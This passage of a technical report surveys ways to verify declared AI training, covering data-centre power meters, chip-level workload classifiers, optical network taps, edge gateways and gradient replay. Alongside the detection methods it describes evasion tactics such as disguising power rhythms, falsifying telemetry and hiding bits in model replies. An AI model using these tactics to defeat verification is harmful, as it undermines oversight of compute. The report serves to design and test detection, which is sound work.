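Here kⱼ is the number of the frequency band chosen in frame j, with bands 0.0625 Hz apart, and L is the logarithm of the power in that band relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalises jumps between frames. A training rhythm that drifts slowly therefore keeps a high score, while inference loses points because its strongest frequencies jump at random. One inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

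At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected 96% to 100% of training runs, depending on how much the frequency drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because each reading then covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm and the rise and fall cancel out. A smart meter that records every 15 minutes would be too slow to detect training this way.

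Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm, including random pauses and mixing in other work. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. The best version hid the rhythm in 73% of five-minute windows without reducing tokens processed per second. But very uneven batches make training less efficient, and in a test with a 30-million-parameter model the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same loss. Over a full day of monitoring, the verifier still caught 87% of such runs.

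These detection rates come entirely from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference part themselves and did not check it against real traces. A real data centre whose inference load was more regular than the simulated one would produce more false alarms.

It is also unclear how far from the building the signal remains usable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, drawing about 10 MW, has no power signature that distinguishes it from other large users. That argument is based on the size of the load, whereas *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines changes in the load and reports that fast meters can detect the training rhythm further upstream in the grid. Even a group of 16 H100 chips draws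 about 26 kW with cooling, and switching it on at night causes a step in power seven to eight times the background noise on a substation meter measuring a load of about 1 MW. In the daytime, ordinary customers cause steps of 30 to 53 kW, which would hide the group unless the verifier could subtract readings from meters further down the line.

### Equipment that smooths the load

The engineers who documented the power swings wanted to remove them. Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies, each of which also affects what a verifier can measure.

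The software remedy, Firefly, monitors each chip's activity every millisecond and starts matrix multiplications whenever the training job's activity drops. It can raise power to the chip's full rating. It slows training by less than 5%, but wastes electricity and uses many ordinary processors for monitoring. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company has adopted a similar approach and validated it on real training jobs.

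NVIDIA's GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how quickly power may rise or fall, and a delay before the chip reduces its power. In a simulation based on the H100 recording, setting the minimum to 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The feature cannot remove the swings completely, because the minimum cannot be set above 90% and brief peaks can reach at least 110%.

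Energy storage in each rack would charge while the chips wait and discharge while they compute. It wastes little energy and could flatten the load more fully than the chip feature, but Choukse and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the chips.

A flat power trace therefore cannot support a claim that no training took place, at least where such equipment is installed. A verifier can't simply demand that the operator switch it off, because utilities can restrict power swings, which gives the operator a legitimate reason to use it. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. This works for storage but not for Firefly or the GB200 feature, because they smooth the load on the chip and no cable carries the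 unsmoothed load.

Partial smoothing may be less of a problem. One of the eight disguises in the simulations raised power in the communication phase towards that of the compute phase, and the tracker still detected every run at every setting. The power swing that remains on a GB200 might therefore be enough for detection, although a test on real smoothed hardware would be much more convincing.

The same tools can also fake the power rhythm of training. Choukse and colleagues demonstrated the GB200 feature with a small program that switched the chips between high and low power in a square wave, without running a model. An operator who had falsely declared a training run could use such a program to make idle chips look busy, though it would not help an operator hide a real run.

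### Classifiers for individual chips

Measurements taken closer to the chip contain more detail. Scher and Thiergart proposed classifying workloads from high-level measures of chip activity. The verifier can either train a classifier on labelled examples of training and inference, or record the signatures of approved workloads and flag anything that looks different. Three later experiments provide quantitative results on these ideas.

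*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) trained a classifier on readings from the chips' own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with an external probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature approach with a similar probe.

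| Experiment | Input | Recordings | Main result | Disguised training of a kind not used to build the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 training (421 of them disguised), 352 inference, 185 non-AI | 98.2% accuracy | 92.2% detected on average, 42.6% for the hardest kind |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one H200, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, plus 680 disguised traces | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three kinds, 48–88% for the fourth |
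| Kimpson | Supply current of one H200, about 200,000 readings a second | 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours, with one small language model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged |

Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings are compute activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the chip's connection to the rest of its server. The classifier, a random forest in which hundreds of decision trees vote, first separates AI from other work, then training from inference.

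They ran five rounds in which one side invented ways to disguise training and the other retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%. Tactics like this evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time before it was retrained on examples of them. The retrained classifier had the most trouble detecting LoRA training, which makes small updates, when it was spread thinly among inference requests.

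Training across several chips was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% even when it was disguised. Rahman and Tajdari credit this partly to the pattern of gathering and summing data over NVLink. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected its side effects. They tested single servers with up to eight chips, so the exchange between servers, which matters most for large runs, remains untested.

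The accuracy figure also looks less reassuring when the classifier runs continuously. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. A chip doing permitted work for a day produces 2,880 such windows, and at that rate the classifier would wrongly flag 88 of them. A verifier would need to wait for a run of flagged windows before investigating.

A bigger weakness is that the operator's software reports the readings, as it does for the byte counters. According to a description of the follow-up project, Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, an evader could insert false readings. Rahman and Tajdari found a partial check by plugging one desktop machine into a smart plug. Some methods of disguising a workload kept the main processor so busy that the machine drew 180 to 230 W more than the chip's reported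 power, compared with 68 to 80 W more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem because the verifier owns it. The clearest sign of training in their traces was the optimiser update, when the chip mostly moves data in memory and its power draw dips briefly. Adding a check for this dip raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. Their disguises also reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%. But the chip was working alone, so it exchanged no gradients. The probe can show that a chip updated a model, which counters and facility meters cannot, but it cannot show that the update came from a shared gradient.

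Kimpson's detector learned only what permitted work looks like, so it did not need to anticipate how an operator might hide training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. Its weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's hardware. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second windows of permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training to them reduced detection to zero for hidden runs in which training and inference shared the chip. This did not increase false alarms, so the verifier could not have used them to notice the problem.

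*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more flexible inspector, a language model that runs locally and reviews usage statistics and logs of the programs each chip executed. To deceive it, an operator would have to keep a false account consistent across all of these records. Under the proposal, a wrongly flagged operator who did not want to reveal the real workload could reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless workload.

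### From a shared rhythm to a particular exchange

If a facility meter shows a steady pulse of several megawatts once a second for a month, training is the most likely explanation. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create similar electrical patterns. Kimpson and colleagues are more cautious, because a regular cycle could also come from servers that process requests in large synchronised batches or from a chip's own power controls.

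The pulse gives little information about the size or purpose of the job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy limits the amount of hidden computation only weakly. The pulse also does not show which chips belong to the job. In a DiLoCo run with one worker per pod, the chips inside each pod could still synchronise at every step and produce a pulse, while the pods rarely exchanged data. A power meter could detect training inside a pod even if the traffic never crosses the links a byte counter watches, but it would give little indication of whether two pods were training the same model.

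Separate power meters on each pod would help somewhat. The power cycles of two unrelated jobs would drift apart as their slowest chips sped up or slowed down, whereas those of pods that synchronise at every training step would stay aligned. But two pods could also keep their power cycles aligned by exchanging a few bytes of timing signals, without exchanging any gradients.

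## Copying traffic with optical taps

A network tap copies everything that passes along a link while the original continues to its destination. Unlike byte counters and power meters, it captures the data itself, so the verifier can later check whether the bytes were gradients. If the verifier owns the tap, software on the operator's machines can't falsify the byte count.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how to tap the compute fabric, the network that carries gradients between nodes. The design puts a passive splitter on every optical scale-out link. A selector connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder, because the full stream is far too large to store. As of April 2026, the design had not been built, and its figures are estimates, although some are based on laboratory tests of individual components.

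### How a splitter works

At each end of an optical link, a module called a transceiver converts electrical signals into light and back. The splitter sits on the fibre between two transceivers. In its simplest form, it is two strands of glass fused side by side. Some of the light in one strand leaks into the other where they touch, in a proportion the manufacturer sets during fusing. One output, called the live leg, continues to the original destination, and the other, called the monitor leg, goes to the verifier's equipment.

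A splitter contains no chip or software and needs no power. *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a guide from the network cabling maker CommScope, says the monitor leg usually gets 10% to 50% of the light and the splitter adds no delay. The splitter diverts the same share of light whether or not anyone is recording, so the operator can't tell from the live leg when the recorder is on.

### The light budget

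Every splitter weakens the live signal, and the link fails if too little light arrives. If a fraction f of the light gets through, the loss in decibels (dB) is −10 log₁₀ f. A 90/10 splitter leaves 90% of the light on the live leg, so in theory the loss is −10 log₁₀ 0.9, or 0.46 dB. Real splitters lose up to another 0.2 dB, and the two joins that connect a splitter to the fibre add about 0.05 dB each, for a total of up to about 0.76 dB.

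Cankaya considers that acceptable on links between units of a few hundred chips. These links typically use single-mode fibre, which has a very narrow core. The margin can be thin, though. On a common type of 400 Gb/s link with a reach of 500 metres, the permitted loss between transceivers falls to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light. Four pairs of connectors at 0.35 dB each account for 1.4 dB of that, and 500 metres of fibre accounts for 0.2 dB. Adding the splitter would leave a margin of about 0.3 dB, less than the 0.5 dB that Cankaya treats as the minimum. Running the cable directly between machines, with two pairs of connectors, would raise the margin to about 1 dB.

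Cankaya cites monitoring data from Meta's data centres in which some links already received far less light than most. Lasers also fade with age. Cankaya judges that even 0.5 dB of extra loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job that needs every chip.

The recorder is harder to supply with enough light, because it receives only a tenth of it. Engineers state absolute power in dBm, where 0 dBm is one milliwatt and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A typical 400 Gb/s transceiver sends between 0 and +3 dBm, or one to two milliwatts, down each of its fibres. The table gives the theoretical result for three splits.

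| Split (live/monitor) | Loss on the live leg | Power reaching the recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 3.0 dB | −3 to 0 dBm |
| 90/10 | 0.46 dB | −10 to −7 dBm |
| 95/5 | 0.22 dB | −13 to −10 dBm |

In a 2024 laboratory test that Cankaya cites, a receiver at this signalling speed needed about −9.7 dBm. With a 90/10 split, the recorder would receive 0.3 dB less than this from the weakest transmitters and 2.7 dB more from the strongest. Avalanche photodiodes, which are more sensitive light detectors, work down to −12.1 dBm in transceivers already on sale, so a 90/10 split would give them enough light even from the weakest transmitters.

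Faster links make the problem worse. At 112 gigabaud, double the symbol rate, the best comparable receiver that Cankaya found needs −4.8 dBm. A 90/10 splitter delivers at most −7 dBm to the monitor leg, which would almost certainly need an optical amplifier.

Published measurements are few but fairly encouraging. Corning, which makes optical fibre and sells taps, tested 400 Gb/s transceivers through a 50/50 splitter at half the distance each was designed for. That split takes far more light from the live leg than Cankaya proposes. Corning's *Optical power strength loss?* (2024) lists 13 transceivers, all of which passed with between 4.3 and 9.1 dB to spare. One receiver made no errors at −11.0 dBm, although the Ethernet standard requires it to work only down to −5.9 dBm. These figures are for received power, whereas the −9.7 dBm is for the difference between the signal's bright and dark levels,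 so they are not directly comparable. A bench test of 13 transceivers also can't show how the weakest links in a large fleet would respond.

Cankaya's later working paper still lists splitting at 53 to 112 gigabaud under realistic conditions as an open question, which the engineering firm Amodo is investigating. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) announces a pilot with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips but gives no splitter measurements.

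### Recording one link at a time

Cankaya works through the sampling for a unit of 256 chips, made up of 32 servers with eight H100 or H200 chips each. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre from units of this type. Eight switches, each with 64 ports running at 400 Gb/s, are assumed to carry the traffic between one unit and the others:

8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s

Cankaya then counts 256 links to tap. This agrees with the 512 ports if each link carries 400 Gb/s in both directions. At full load the links would produce 25.6 TB every second, or more than two million TB a day, so storing all of it is not feasible.

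Cankaya puts splitters on all 256 links, because the operator could send hidden traffic over any link left untapped, and reduces the volume by recording each link for only part of the time. An optical switch directs the light from one link at a time to the recorder and leaves the rest unconnected. The target is to record 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s.

Recording one link at a time doesn't bring the rate down to the target. One direction of one link carries 400 Gb/s, which is 1/512 of the total, or about 0.2%. Recording it continuously would capture 20 times the target, so the recorder can run only about 5% of the time. It could, for example, switch to a new link every second and record for 50 milliseconds. Each recording would hold up to 2.5 GB, and each unit would record about 220 TB a day at full load. The limit comes mostly from storage and the price of optical parts, since a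 mid-range programmable chip can already hash a 400 Gb/s stream.

Gradient synchronisation suits this kind of sampling because it happens repeatedly. Suppose a hidden job exchanges gradients over two of the 256 links for ten seconds at a time. With one recording per second, the chance of catching any given exchange is about 7.5%. After 100 exchanges, the chance of having caught at least one is more than 99.9%. A single short transfer, such as a finished model moving from one unit to another, could easily go unrecorded.

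The verifier also has to match each recording to a part of the training. A gradient depends on both the model and the batch, and it contains so many numbers that even a fragment is effectively unique. But without knowing where a fragment came from, the verifier would have to search an enormous recomputation for it. Cankaya proposes that the operator label every transfer with its job, training step, layer and type of data. These labels are unverified claims, but the verifier can use them to find which part of the declared training to recompute.

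### What the sampler would cost

A selector with 256 inputs would cost $10,000 to $15,000, an estimate extrapolated from the retail price of a 64-input model. Cankaya allows $5,000 for the programmable chip that processes the recording and puts the total at about $25,000, including splices and other parts. The monitored unit costs about $12 million, based on an estimate of $9.3 billion for the 200,000 chips and buildings of Colossus 1. The sampler would therefore add about 0.2% to that cost, not counting guards, inspections or locked enclosures.

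The figure could also be too low because a 400 Gb/s link of this kind uses eight fibres, four for each direction, according to the specifications for one transceiver, NVIDIA's *MMS4X00-NM-T 800G Twin-port OSFP to 2x400G Single Mode 500m*. The recorder needs the light from all four to reconstruct the data travelling in one direction. If that takes four selectors, they alone would cost $40,000 to $60,000. The total would still be well under 1% of the price of the unit. Cankaya lists the spreading of data over several fibres among the unsolved problems.

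Supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. Cankaya cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 15 million H100s. At one selector per 256 chips, that stock would need about 58,600 selectors. Epoch AI projects growth to about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2027, which would need about 390,600 selectors. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 optical circuit switches in 2023, and forecasters expected a little over 50,000 in 2029, although they have since raised their market forecasts. Cankaya therefore suggests starting with taps at the edge of the site, adding taps on the storage network within about a year, and extending them to the compute fabric over several years.

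### Links a splitter cannot copy

Passive splitters work only on suitable optical fibre, and much of the heaviest traffic in an AI data centre doesn't travel over it. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 chips exchange data over copper at up to 130 TB/s. A splitter can't divide these electrical signals, so copying them requires equipment that reads each signal and sends it on again. At these speeds, the equipment has to undo severe distortion first.

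Cankaya considers two ways of tapping copper. NVIDIA could redesign its switch chips to send copies of sampled traffic to a monitoring port, which would add no delay but would depend entirely on NVIDIA's cooperation. Or a verifier could insert retimers, devices that clean up and retransmit electrical signals, and have their manufacturer add an output for the copy. Current retimers delay a signal by about 60 nanoseconds per pass, and those for the newest links would probably add more. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing.

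Copper domains are also growing. In April 2026, Cankaya expected a successor to NVL72, NVL576, to have about 150 TB of fast memory, and thought one rack could pretrain a model then at the frontier. The memory would be sufficient, since a model with 6 trillion parameters takes 48 TB at about eight bytes per parameter, the ratio implied by Lucid Computing's estimates for training. Speed is more doubtful. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, so each of the rack's 576 chips would have to be about 28 times as fast as an H100 to finish in the same time. An operator with months to spare might still accept a slower run on one rack, where no gradient would cross a tapped link.

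Google's TPUs create a similar but much larger gap. A TPU pod can contain more than 9,000 chips before it needs scale-out links, so taps on those links alone could miss an entire frontier training run. Some connections inside a pod are optical, but they send light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelength. The circulators that separate the two directions lose some of the light, and the pod's optical switches lose much of the rest, leaving little for a splitter. The verifier could ask Google to install ordinary transceivers, but the pod would then need about twice as much switching capacity.

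Short links inside NVIDIA-based units often use multimode fibre, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. By Cankaya's calculation, the live leg could tolerate only a 95/5 split, and only with direct cabling. The monitor leg would then be too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier exists for that wavelength. Switching one level of the network to single-mode fibre would cost about 0.1% of the price of the data centre if planned from the start, or about 1% as a later replacement. New data centres are already moving to single-mode fibre, so the monitoring gap from multimode links should shrink, while the gap from copper links grows.

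Recordings that show no undeclared gradient exchange can therefore be evidence that none took place between racks or pods, but not that none took place inside them.

### Encrypted links

If the chips encrypt their traffic, the tap copies only ciphertext. The verifier can still measure how much data passed and when, but can't compare the contents with a gradient without the key. On most encrypted links the operator's servers hold the temporary keys, so the operator can save these and release them for checking after the session ends, when they no longer protect live traffic.

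This fails if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Such an environment can create a key, use it and erase it, after which neither the operator nor the chip's manufacturer can recover it. Even an honest operator then couldn't show what a recording contained, and a dishonest one could use the missing key as an excuse.

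As of April 2026, Cankaya judged that most frontier AI computing still ran on unencrypted internal networks. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators did not encrypt the links between chips. NVIDIA is moving towards encryption across its processors and NVLink, but Cankaya expected low-overhead encryption of traffic between NVIDIA servers to arrive no earlier than the Rubin generation.

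The simplest solution is to agree to leave tapped links unencrypted. However, the sealed environment is meant to hide customers' data from the data-centre owner, and customers would lose that protection. Cankaya argues that taps at the edge of the site could partly make up for this by exposing any attempt to send customer data out. But they would not stop the owner from reading the data inside the building. The other options are to run the compliance check within the sealed environment, which means trusting the chip's manufacturer, or to use an active tap that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic as it passes. An active tap would add delay on the links where training is most sensitive to it.

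### Taps at the edge of the site

Traffic between a data centre and the outside world is much easier to record than traffic on the scale-out links. Cankaya estimates that a 256-chip unit serving a language model at full capacity produces 385,000 tokens per second. Each token leaves in a formatted message of about 250 bytes, for a total of 0.77 Gb/s. The unit's scale-out links can carry about 266,000 times as much, so a verifier can record all the external traffic but has to sample the traffic on those links.

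*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for such a tap, called a Secure Gateway Device. It would usually sit just inside the facility, after a gateway has decrypted the incoming traffic. The device hashes the contents of every message in both directions and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the messages and must produce any that the verifier asks for. If 0.1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

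The device also removes hiding places for secret messages. It overwrites parts of the packet headers that software can normally fill with arbitrary numbers, and it delays packets to release them on a fixed schedule. Similar equipment has handled 100 Gb/s links, but this device had not yet been built, and a Python simulation of it ran at about 39 Mb/s.

An edge tap captures what goes into a training job and what comes out, such as instructions, data and model outputs. It records no gradients from a job that runs within one site. If a run is split between two sites, its gradients have to travel between them and would pass through both edge taps. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device doesn't directly prevent a hidden job. They aim to stop the operator from getting the job's results out of the building.

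Stopping the results of hidden jobs from leaving the cluster is difficult because the operator can hide them in ordinary replies. When a verifier recomputes a language model's answer, tiny rounding differences sometimes change which word the model picks, so the check has to allow some variation. This leaves room for an estimated 0.1 hidden bits per token. In the worst case, where the operator controls every reply, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 Mb/s, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days. Software that gives exactly the same result each time would remove most of this leeway, and recent work at DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab achieves this. But some hidden jobs have very small results, such as a short answer or a research finding, and no edge tap could reliably block those.

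Storage taps can provide another kind of evidence by recording which datasets a job reads and when it saves a checkpoint. These records help a verifier check that the workers updated the model. Cankaya thinks a verifier could hash all of this traffic. DeepSeek's storage system, for example, peaks at about 40 GB/s but averages only about 3 GB/s, so several units could share hashing equipment.

| Position of the tap | What it can capture | Traffic per 256-chip unit | Share recorded | Estimated cost of parts |
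|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the site | Instructions, prompts, replies | 0.77 Gb/s | All, as hashes | About 0.01% of the data centre |
| Storage network | Datasets, models, checkpoints | About 3 Tb/s of capacity | All, as hashes | Under 1% |
| Scale-out links | Gradients, some activations | 204.8 Tb/s | About 0.01% | About 0.2% |

The edge estimate allows for 100 times the calculated traffic because Cankaya had no data on what other traffic crosses the boundary of a real AI data centre.

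### Making taps acceptable to both sides

Stock exchanges already use taps to collect evidence about firms that may want to hide what they did. According to Cankaya's working paper, Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network, where European rules require timestamped records. This is good evidence that the equipment can work accurately at high speed, but weaker evidence that it would work under an agreement between rival states, because the exchange chose and operates its own devices. In an AI data centre, the verifier's devices would handle the operator's most valuable secrets inside the operator's own building.

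For their edge tap, Cankaya and colleagues propose an arrangement in which neither party has to trust the other's processors:

1. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends out the hashes over a fibre.
2. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy. The operator computes the same hashes independently and checks that nothing else is leaving.
3. A device belonging to the operator receives the hashes and sends them on at fixed times, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself.
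4. Another splitter returns a copy of this final signal to the verifier's processor, which checks that the operator's device changed nothing.

Both parties need to trust only the splitters and the cabling, which they can inspect. The operator can examine the fused glass under a microscope or take a randomly chosen splitter to a laboratory. Splitters on the compute fabric also address the operator's worry that the verifier might tamper with a training run, because the monitoring equipment only receives light and doesn't retransmit the live signal.

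Hashes alone can still reveal information about a message, because a verifier who suspects that it contains a particular text can hash that text and look for a match. Cankaya proposes dividing the traffic into blocks so that the verifier would have to guess too many combinations at once.

The two sides also need random numbers that neither controls. For the header fields, each side's device commits to a secret number, then both reveal them and the tap combines them. Choosing which fabric link to record is harder, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could move hidden traffic elsewhere. Cankaya leaves the sampling rules to later work. The verifier could solve this by committing to its number beforehand and revealing it only after the recording. The operator could not predict the choice, but could check afterward that it was random.

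Hashing works less well for gradients than for messages at the edge. The operator can't keep all the fabric traffic in case the verifier asks for some of it, and a recomputed gradient that differs by a single bit produces a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests that the taps store the sampled data itself. The recorder would then contain readable pieces of the operator's gradients and would have to stay inside the facility, guarded by both sides. The operator would also want an independent copy of each recording to check what the verifier's equipment had captured. Splitting the monitor leg equally to make this copy would weaken the signal by another 3 dB, and with a 90/10 tap even the strongest transmitters would deliver slightly less light than the laboratory receiver needs. The design would need avalanche photodiodes or amplifiers from the start.

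## Checking that captured traffic is the declared gradient

Well-made filler traffic can look much like a gradient, so the verifier has to compare a tap's recording with what the declared job would have produced. The leading designs use commit-then-challenge. The verifier collects hashes of the traffic as it passes, then later picks random pieces that the operator must explain.

### From the wire to a verdict

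Cankaya's working paper follows one user's request through such a system. A captured gradient could go through the same steps, although it would be harder to replay and compare. In the earlier example of four nodes training an 8-billion-parameter model, suppose the tap records 50 milliseconds of traffic from node 2 to node 3.

1. The tap hashes the recording and sends out the hash. Both sides store it, so the operator can no longer swap the data for something else.
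2. The operator adds an entry to the manifest, giving the job, the training step, the layers and the type of data. A private version holds the details. A public version may hold only broad labels, which let the verifier aim challenges at gradients rather than file downloads.
3. Later, the verifier picks entries at random and sends the challenge over a one-way link into a sealed facility at the operator's site.
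4. The operator gives the facility the recorded data and everything needed to repeat the computation, including the starting weights, the batches, the code and a description of the hardware and software.
5. Computers in the facility check the data against the hash and rerun the declared computation.
6. They compare the result with the recording. If the two match, the facility releases little more than the hash it checked.

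The facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster would do the whole check, and no result would leave the facility unless they agreed. Ordinary AI chips would do the heavy computation, and a much simpler device would compare their result with the operator's claimed answer. The AI chips would never receive that answer, so a compromised chip couldn't just repeat it.

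If the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault. They also have to investigate if the clusters disagree. The verifier's own cluster could be rigged to disagree in order to leak one bit of information, so Cankaya proposes agreeing on a limit for such faults.

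*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a protocol that works with smaller pieces. Its taps also record samples of the kernels, the short programs that AI chips run. The verifier reruns some of these on chips that both sides have secured, to confirm that the kernels do what they appear to do. It must then show that the kernels and data together amount to the declared training code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The verifier could work out which kernels the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the captured kernels.

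A replay confirms only that the declared program produces the captured numbers, so the verifier also has to inspect what the program's code does. Baker and colleagues describe a program that is supposed to train a model but overwrites the weights with values hidden in its data. Replaying that program would still give a perfect match.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation gave a certain result and reveal nothing else about it, might eventually replace the sealed facility. They are still slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, and that result covers only inference.

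### Partial sums in a ring

A fragment of an all-reduce can depend on the data of many workers, whereas a reply to a user depends on one model and one prompt. In the four-worker ring described earlier, chunk a starts as worker 1's gradient and gains another worker's contribution at each hop until the sum is complete.

| Round | Link | Captured fragment | Workers' batches to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
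| 1 | 1 to 2 | a₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | a₁ + a₂ | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 4 | a₁ + a₂ + a₃ | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | A, the full sum | 4 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | A | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 3 | A | 4 |

If the tap between nodes 2 and 3 caught part of a₁ + a₂, the facility would load the weights from the start of that step. It would run forward and backward passes on worker 1's and worker 2's batches separately, then add the two gradients. If the tap caught the same chunk in round 6, the facility would need all four batches.

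Across the six rounds, a check requires three batches on average. In a ring of N workers, the average is N/2 batches during the reduce-scatter and N during the all-gather, or 3N/4 overall. Checking one fragment from a ring of 1,000 workers would mean repeating about 750 workers' computation for that step, but it would test the declarations about all of those workers, because a wrong batch from any one of them would change the sum.

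Recording only a small piece of the gradient doesn't save much work in the replay. A 50-millisecond recording holds up to 1.25 billion two-byte numbers, about a sixth of this model's gradient. But the gradient for any layer depends on the loss at the end of the model, so the replay has to run the whole forward pass and then work backward to that layer.

The operator could reduce the computation needed for verification by also committing to each worker's own gradient before the exchange. The facility could then check the addition directly and replay the batch of one randomly chosen worker. However, if one of k gradients were false, each check would have only a 1 in k chance of catching it.

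### Sharding, compression and lost packets

In fully sharded training, two-thirds of the traffic is parameters if parameters and gradients take the same number of bytes. The facility can compare the parameters with the model's weights for that step without running any batches. The rest of the traffic is partial sums from the reduce-scatter. The complete gradient never crosses the network, because the last worker to add its share keeps the result. The verifier can see the gradient's effect only in the parameters sent during the next step.

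Large runs often shard the model within each node and combine gradients between nodes. A fragment captured between nodes is then already a sum over all the chips in at least one node. With eight chips per node, replaying even the first hop requires the batches from all eight chips.

If the operator compresses gradients, the facility has to apply the same compression to its own result. Some methods use random numbers or carry the unsent part of the gradient into the next step, so the operator has to record those as well. Storing numbers in four bits hides most small rounding differences, but a value near the boundary between two of the 16 levels can be rounded to the other level, which turns a tiny difference into a large one.

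Lost packets are a bigger problem. *OPTIREDUCE* (Warraich, Shabtai and colleagues, 2025) describes an all-reduce for shared clouds, where one slow link can delay every worker. Workers wait for a limited time, then continue without any numbers that haven't arrived. When GPT-2 was trained this way on eight workers, 0.05% to 0.18% of gradient entries were lost, and the model still reached the same accuracy.

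Network conditions determine which entries go missing, so a replay can't reproduce the result unless each receiver logs its losses. OptiReduce can also encode gradients with a Hadamard transform, in which case one missing entry could slightly change every number in its block. A dishonest operator could blame deliberate changes on such losses.

OptiReduce would also help a verifier because each worker sends the pieces of its gradient directly to the workers responsible for adding them up, which then send out the totals. If no packets are lost, half the traffic consists of individual workers' gradients, and the facility can check each of those by replaying one worker's batch.

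Some networks add gradients inside their switches. The link from a worker to its switch then carries only that worker's gradient, which is simpler to check. The total is harder to reproduce if the switch's order of addition is unknown. According to *Purlin* (2026), a paper on software for group communication, NVIDIA's NVLink switches appear to use an unspecified order. Warraich and colleagues mention two other systems, SwitchML and ATP, that use fixed-point numbers in programmable switches. Fixed-point numbers add like integers, so the total is the same in any order if none grows too large for its format.

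### Why a correct replay can fail

Training software usually stores gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even integers:

(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

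In the first line, adding 1 gives a number halfway between two representable values, and the chip rounds it back down. The same happens with the second 1. In the second line, the chip adds the two ones first, then adds the resulting 2 to the large number, so nothing is lost. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, the same problem begins at 256.

A ring adds the workers' values in a different order for each chunk. It calculates ((a₁ + a₂) + a₃) + a₄ for chunk a, but ((b₂ + b₃) + b₄) + b₁ for chunk b. A replay that always started with worker 1 would use the right order for chunk a and the wrong one for the other three. A tree might calculate (a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄) instead. The order and grouping can also vary within each worker, because every matrix multiplication adds many products, and chips and software versions group them differently.

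Any of these differences could make an honest operator fail a hash comparison. The replay therefore has to reproduce every rounding decision, or the verifier has to compare the numbers instead of their hashes.

### Reproducing every rounding decision

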